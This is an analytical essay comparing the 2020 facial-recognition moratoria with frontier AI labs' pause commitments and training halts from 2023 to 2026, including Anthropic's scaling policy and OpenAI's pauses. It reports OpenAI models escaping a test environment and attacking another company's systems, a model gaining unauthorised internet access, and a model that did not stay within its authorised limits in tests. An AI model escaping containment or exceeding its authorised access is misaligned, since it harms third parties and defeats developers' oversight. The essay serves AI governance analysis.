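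Grace also pointed out that countries with quite different cultures have become similarly cautious about some technologies. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Facial recognition counts against her argument, because the EU restricted live police use by law while Congress passed nothing and the Chinese government had made AI a national priority. Governments seem to agree more readily about experiments on embryos than about tools their own police want.

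The two cases also differ in the number of possible replacements. Police who lost one vendor had many others to choose from, while the Future of Life Institute said that its pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. Aguirre later added that the supply chain for the specialised chips runs through a few companies, so governments could enforce a limit there without inspecting every developer. He compared large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium. By his figures, a top consumer graphics card would need about a thousand years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Toyama's worry that digital technology is too easy to copy therefore applies much less to training a frontier model than to copying one that someone has leaked or released.

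However, the institute conceded that the necessary rules and institutions would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up would therefore be too short to complete that work, and a longer one would be open to Smith's warning. Amazon had given Congress a year to write rules for a much simpler product, and Congress did not pass any in that time.

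## Pauses by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026, compared with 2020

The pause letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the labs continued. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to stop training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026. Later that year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both halted some of their training.

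### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each level required stronger protection against misuse and theft than the one below.

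Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with a level's safety procedures. By scaling it meant making models more capable, through either more computing power or better algorithms. The process had these steps:

1. Anthropic would test a model for the next level's abilities whenever the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, and also every three months.
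2. The tests would give an early warning. Anthropic aimed for a model that triggered one to be about a sixfold increase in computing power short of the real danger.
3. After a warning, training could continue if the next level's protections were ready. If they were not, Anthropic would pause and study how dangerous the model was.
4. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, update the policy and carry on.
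5. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to partners during one. None of the three companies that limited facial recognition in 2020 announced similar preparations, presumably because they had little revenue at stake.

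Anthropic's promise went further than the 2020 pledges because it covered training, which only IBM had offered to stop. But the company ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company.

Under the policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments first. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

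Anthropic weakened several details before it dropped the main promise. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company removed the sixfold safety margin and lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it activated the ASL-3 protections the same month. It argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but the exclusion, like Amazon's service terms, shows how a company can narrow a pledge just as the pledge starts to matter.

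### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The company now argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In 2023, Anthropic had allowed this argument only in an extreme emergency. Brad Smith of Microsoft made a very similar argument about facial recognition in June 2020.

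In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more specific reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. The US government had also moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favour competitiveness. Finally, a single company could not provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. RAND, a research institute, had called the strictest security standard in its report on protecting model weights "currently not possible".

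Anthropic said it could have written easy requirements for the higher levels and complied with them, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic revised its policy openly, which compares well with IBM's failure to define its pledge.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists the situations in which it makes promises that depend on competitors:

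| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay development and release until its own measures are at least as good |
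| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic's promises to delay therefore do not apply to weaker models. They also do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and only some are careful. Version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, kept the appendix on competitors.

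Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments.

People also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Another replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them that way more than a dozen times.

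The critics have the better reading of the 2023 text. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures lagged, and the text made no general exception for competition. But the policy always allowed amendments, and Anthropic made this one through a public procedure. It did so before it reached the higher levels, where it expected the requirements to be hardest to meet. Nobody can therefore point to a required pause that Anthropic refused, but a promise does not constrain a company much if the company can repeal it once keeping it looks burdensome.

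### The halts of 2026

The most visible training halts began at OpenAI. In July 2026 some of its models got out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

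OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training continued, so the pause was partial.

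OpenAI was also worried about its unreleased model Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and it slowed the model's development and release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Axios noted that only six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause.

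OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Like Amazon in 2020, it was withholding part of a finished product from some customers.

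Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. On 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and the company paused again, this time stopping reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

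OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

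During that pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Here too, OpenAI was withholding a model it had already trained.

The clearest training pause was Anthropic's. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei denied that any safety incident had caused the delay. He said Anthropic had decided to require stronger safeguards and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller-scale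 research continued.

Developers' promises did not reliably predict which of them paused. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop under defined conditions, and it added protections when its models approached the first threshold. It later dropped the promise, and nine months after that it postponed a flagship model. Amodei's reason for the delay fits neither situation in which the new policy requires one, so Anthropic seems to have done more than the policy required.

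### Calls for a common pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for coordinated pacing in a letter. Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally.

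*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft took four days to announce restrictions on facial recognition. After one company takes a position, agreeing becomes less risky for its rivals and staying silent becomes riskier. But Amazon and Microsoft announced specific limits in 2020, while the labs' leaders mostly talked about what the industry should do.

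*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. It notes that any leading company could slow down at any time, but that the proposals relied on the others doing the same and, to some extent, on government.

The only agreement by early December 2026 was about supervision. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of these milestones is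 a pause or a condition for one.

In his November essay, the second part of the September one, Amodei called for a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. He argued that only law could ensure that most companies complied. Smith had reached the same conclusion about facial recognition, but Microsoft wanted rules that would let sales to police continue, while Amodei's would let a regulator stop a product.

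Hardly anyone in 2026 seems to have mentioned the facial recognition moratoria. OpenAI did not mention them in its August and September posts, nor did Anthropic in explaining its revised policy. Huamani and Chan quoted Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who instead compared AI with airlines, an industry that does not tolerate crashes. Somebody may have drawn the comparison with the moratoria in a speech or a forum post, but if so, it did not become part of the main argument.

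### What the pauses cost

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote that tightening its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its most concrete figure is for the monitoring it introduced, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI will need that extra computing power for as long as it keeps the monitoring.

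Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI also said it would hold off on selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. This could be a large sacrifice, though a company recovering from security incidents might have struggled to sell its shares at a good price anyway. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and announced its postponement 11 days later. More than 100 of its employees were moving to safety, security and compliance work, and dozens had already moved.

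These costs are only vaguely known, but they are plainly more than the very small sums the companies gave up in 2020. The cost of delaying a new model depends largely on whether rivals catch up in the meantime.

### How far rivals limit the delay

Suppose a leading developer pauses for *p* months while a follower *L* months behind keeps progressing at the leader's normal pace. The pause then delays the frontier, meaning the best model anyone has, by at most the smaller of *p* and *L*.

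The table shows each company's progress for a six-month pause and a four-month lead, in months from the leader's position when the pause begins.

| Months since the pause began | Frontier without a pause | Leader | Follower | Frontier with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

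The follower catches up with the leader four months into the six-month pause. The follower then leads, so the last two months of the pause do not delay the frontier any further and leave the former leader two months behind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best models overall by roughly four months. This lag is the right value of *L* only if all the leading closed developers stop together. If one of them pauses alone, its nearest rival is probably another closed developer, which may be only weeks behind or already ahead. If that rival were two weeks behind, Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay the frontier by two weeks.

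The pauses of 2026 were short compared with a four-month lead. OpenAI's two halts to reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total, a fifth of such a lead, and Anthropic's postponement would use up about a third. Neither company stopped all its work, so each probably lost less ground than that.

The assumption of equal pace could be wrong in either direction. Followers often learn from the leader's published research and released models, so they might slow down once the leader stopped. The delay could then exceed *L*. But customers, staff and investors might move to the followers and speed them up. The leader could also keep improving its methods during the pause and make up much of the lost time afterwards.

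Developers can also pause for reasons other than delaying frontier development. OpenAI stopped to secure its own research systems, and that benefit does not depend on what its rivals do.

Amazon had no such lead in police facial recognition, because rivals were already selling equivalent products. With *L* at zero, its moratorium could reduce how much police used the software but could not delay advances in the software's capabilities. When a frontier developer pauses, nobody can replace it for a period, but it may lose its position altogether if it pauses for too long.

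Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic will delay development if it is clearly ahead, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. That is about when a longer pause would stop delaying the frontier. This won't satisfy someone who simply doesn't want to build a dangerous model, because it lets a company resume dangerous work when a rival catches up. A second dangerous model can also add to the risk, even if it isn't the most capable.

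### Coordinated pausing

If the length of a useful pause depends on the nearest developer that keeps going, the obvious remedy is for the leading developers to stop together. Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to do this in *Coordinated pausing*, published eleven days after Anthropic's 2023 policy took effect. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and pause when a model failed. The developer of that model would notify the others, who would also stop work on similar models. During the pause, that developer would study the dangerous ability and add protections, and everyone would resume only when the models met a safety threshold.

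The pause would cover more than training. Developers would also hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that outsiders could not use it to catch up. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
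| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They liked voluntary pausing least, because money, prestige or national interest could easily outweigh public pressure. They wanted a legal requirement eventually, and thought a mutual auditor was the best realistic option in the meantime.

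Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. Rivals who agree to stop developing a product risk violating both. American courts might not accept the defence that the agreement served the public.

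Alaga and Schuett suggested ways to reduce the risk. Developers could make separate commitments without discussing them, or warn one another about a dangerous ability without mentioning plans to pause. They should not agree on prices or output in ways that would bring them a profit, or retaliate against companies that refuse to join. An auditor could pass on the warnings so that rivals did not communicate directly. Governments could also create an exemption, as they have for matters of public importance in other industries.

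Most of these precautions weaken the scheme. Companies that cannot discuss their plans to pause cannot be sure that anyone else will stop, so pausing becomes voluntary again. The precautions weaken the mutual auditor arrangement least, because each company signs a contract only with the auditor. The auditor would still have to be trustworthy, since a developer in the lead might trigger a false alarm to hold its rivals back, and one that was behind might want a pause to catch up.

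The three facial recognition announcements of 2020 exemplified the voluntary version. Each company avoided the legal problem by acting alone, and they stopped such different things because each chose its own terms. The White House accord of 2026 includes part of what a stronger version would need, because each signatory agreed to hire an auditor. But its published milestones do not require auditors to warn other companies or give auditors the power to order a pause.

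In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that critics exaggerated the danger of China catching up, partly because American developers would not pause for long enough. That is still a fair answer for a pause of a few weeks, but not for the six months the 2023 letter requested, if any capable developer outside the agreement is only four months behind.

### The five questions applied to each pause

The table compares the company pledges of 2020 with the main pauses that frontier developers promised or carried out, using the same five questions.

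| Case | What stopped? | What did it cost? | Who could enforce it? | Did rivals fill the gap? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2020 | Sales and, by its own account, research | Very little; the business had no significant revenue | Nobody | They already had; specialist vendors supplied most police | No end date, but IBM signed a contract to build a police system in 2023 |
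| Amazon, 2020 | Police use, later narrowed to face comparison in criminal investigations | Very little; it had few known police customers | Nobody; Amazon judges its own compliance | They could have at once, though its one known active police customer stopped searching instead | One year, then extended with no end date |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Future sales to US police | Nothing at once; it had no police customers | Nobody, though it has screened customers since 2022 | There was no gap to fill | Still in force, because no national law has passed |
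| Anthropic's 2023 promise | Training and release, if safeguards lagged | Anthropic expected a high cost at higher levels | Its own board, which could also amend it | Not tested | 29 months, until Anthropic changed the policy |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, and Astra's release | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | Nobody | No clear sign; the halt was short | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
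| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | No figure | Nobody | No clear sign; other training went on | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | No figure | Nobody; outside reviewers had not verified its earlier fixes | No clear sign; the halt was short | 11 days, until OpenAI judged its systems secure |
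| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | Sales of a new model, with no figure | Nobody | Rivals were selling other models | No end date reported |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next flagship model | At least six weeks' delay, with staff moved to other work | Nobody | Too early to tell | Planned to end in January 2027 at the earliest |

Enforcement barely changed between 2020 and 2026, as every halt depended on the company that announced it. The 2020 pledges cost almost nothing and have lasted six years in some form, while the training halts were expensive and lasted days or weeks. This is what one would expect if companies keep up a pause for as long as it is cheap. But the training halts also had a narrower purpose, and a company that stops to repair its security has a good reason to resume once the repairs are done.

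OpenAI's training halts therefore count as conditional moratoria that ended because OpenAI judged that their conditions had been met, whereas Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise because it changed its mind.

### Whether a sales halt is evidence about a training halt

A sceptic could argue that the facial recognition pledges are no guide to training pauses, because refusing a customer is easy to undo and doesn't slow a company's research. On this view, the pledges showed only that companies will turn away some buyers, which was already clear.

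Amazon faced intense public pressure in 2020 but gave up very little revenue, so the episode does not show how it would have acted with a large business at stake. This weakens the argument that a company willing to give up revenue under public pressure in one kind of halt might also do so in the other.

The pressure to pause also came from a different source in 2026. Amazon changed its policy during mass protests, although nothing new had gone wrong with Rekognition. OpenAI stopped training after its own models had got out of its control, and it would have had reasons to stop even if the public had never found out. A vendor of police software has less to fear from its own product than an AI developer whose models escape from its test systems, so a frontier developer is more likely to pause than the 2020 case suggests, if it recognizes the danger. Anthropic's November postponement is better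 evidence about willingness to give up revenue than OpenAI's pause, because Anthropic said there had been no incident.

The sceptic's argument also applies to only some of the 2026 halts. OpenAI delayed Astra, limited access to its most advanced cyber functions and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, each time holding back a product it had already built or nearly finished. These decisions are comparable to the 2020 pledges, but OpenAI gave up more because it held back its most advanced models rather than a minor cloud service.
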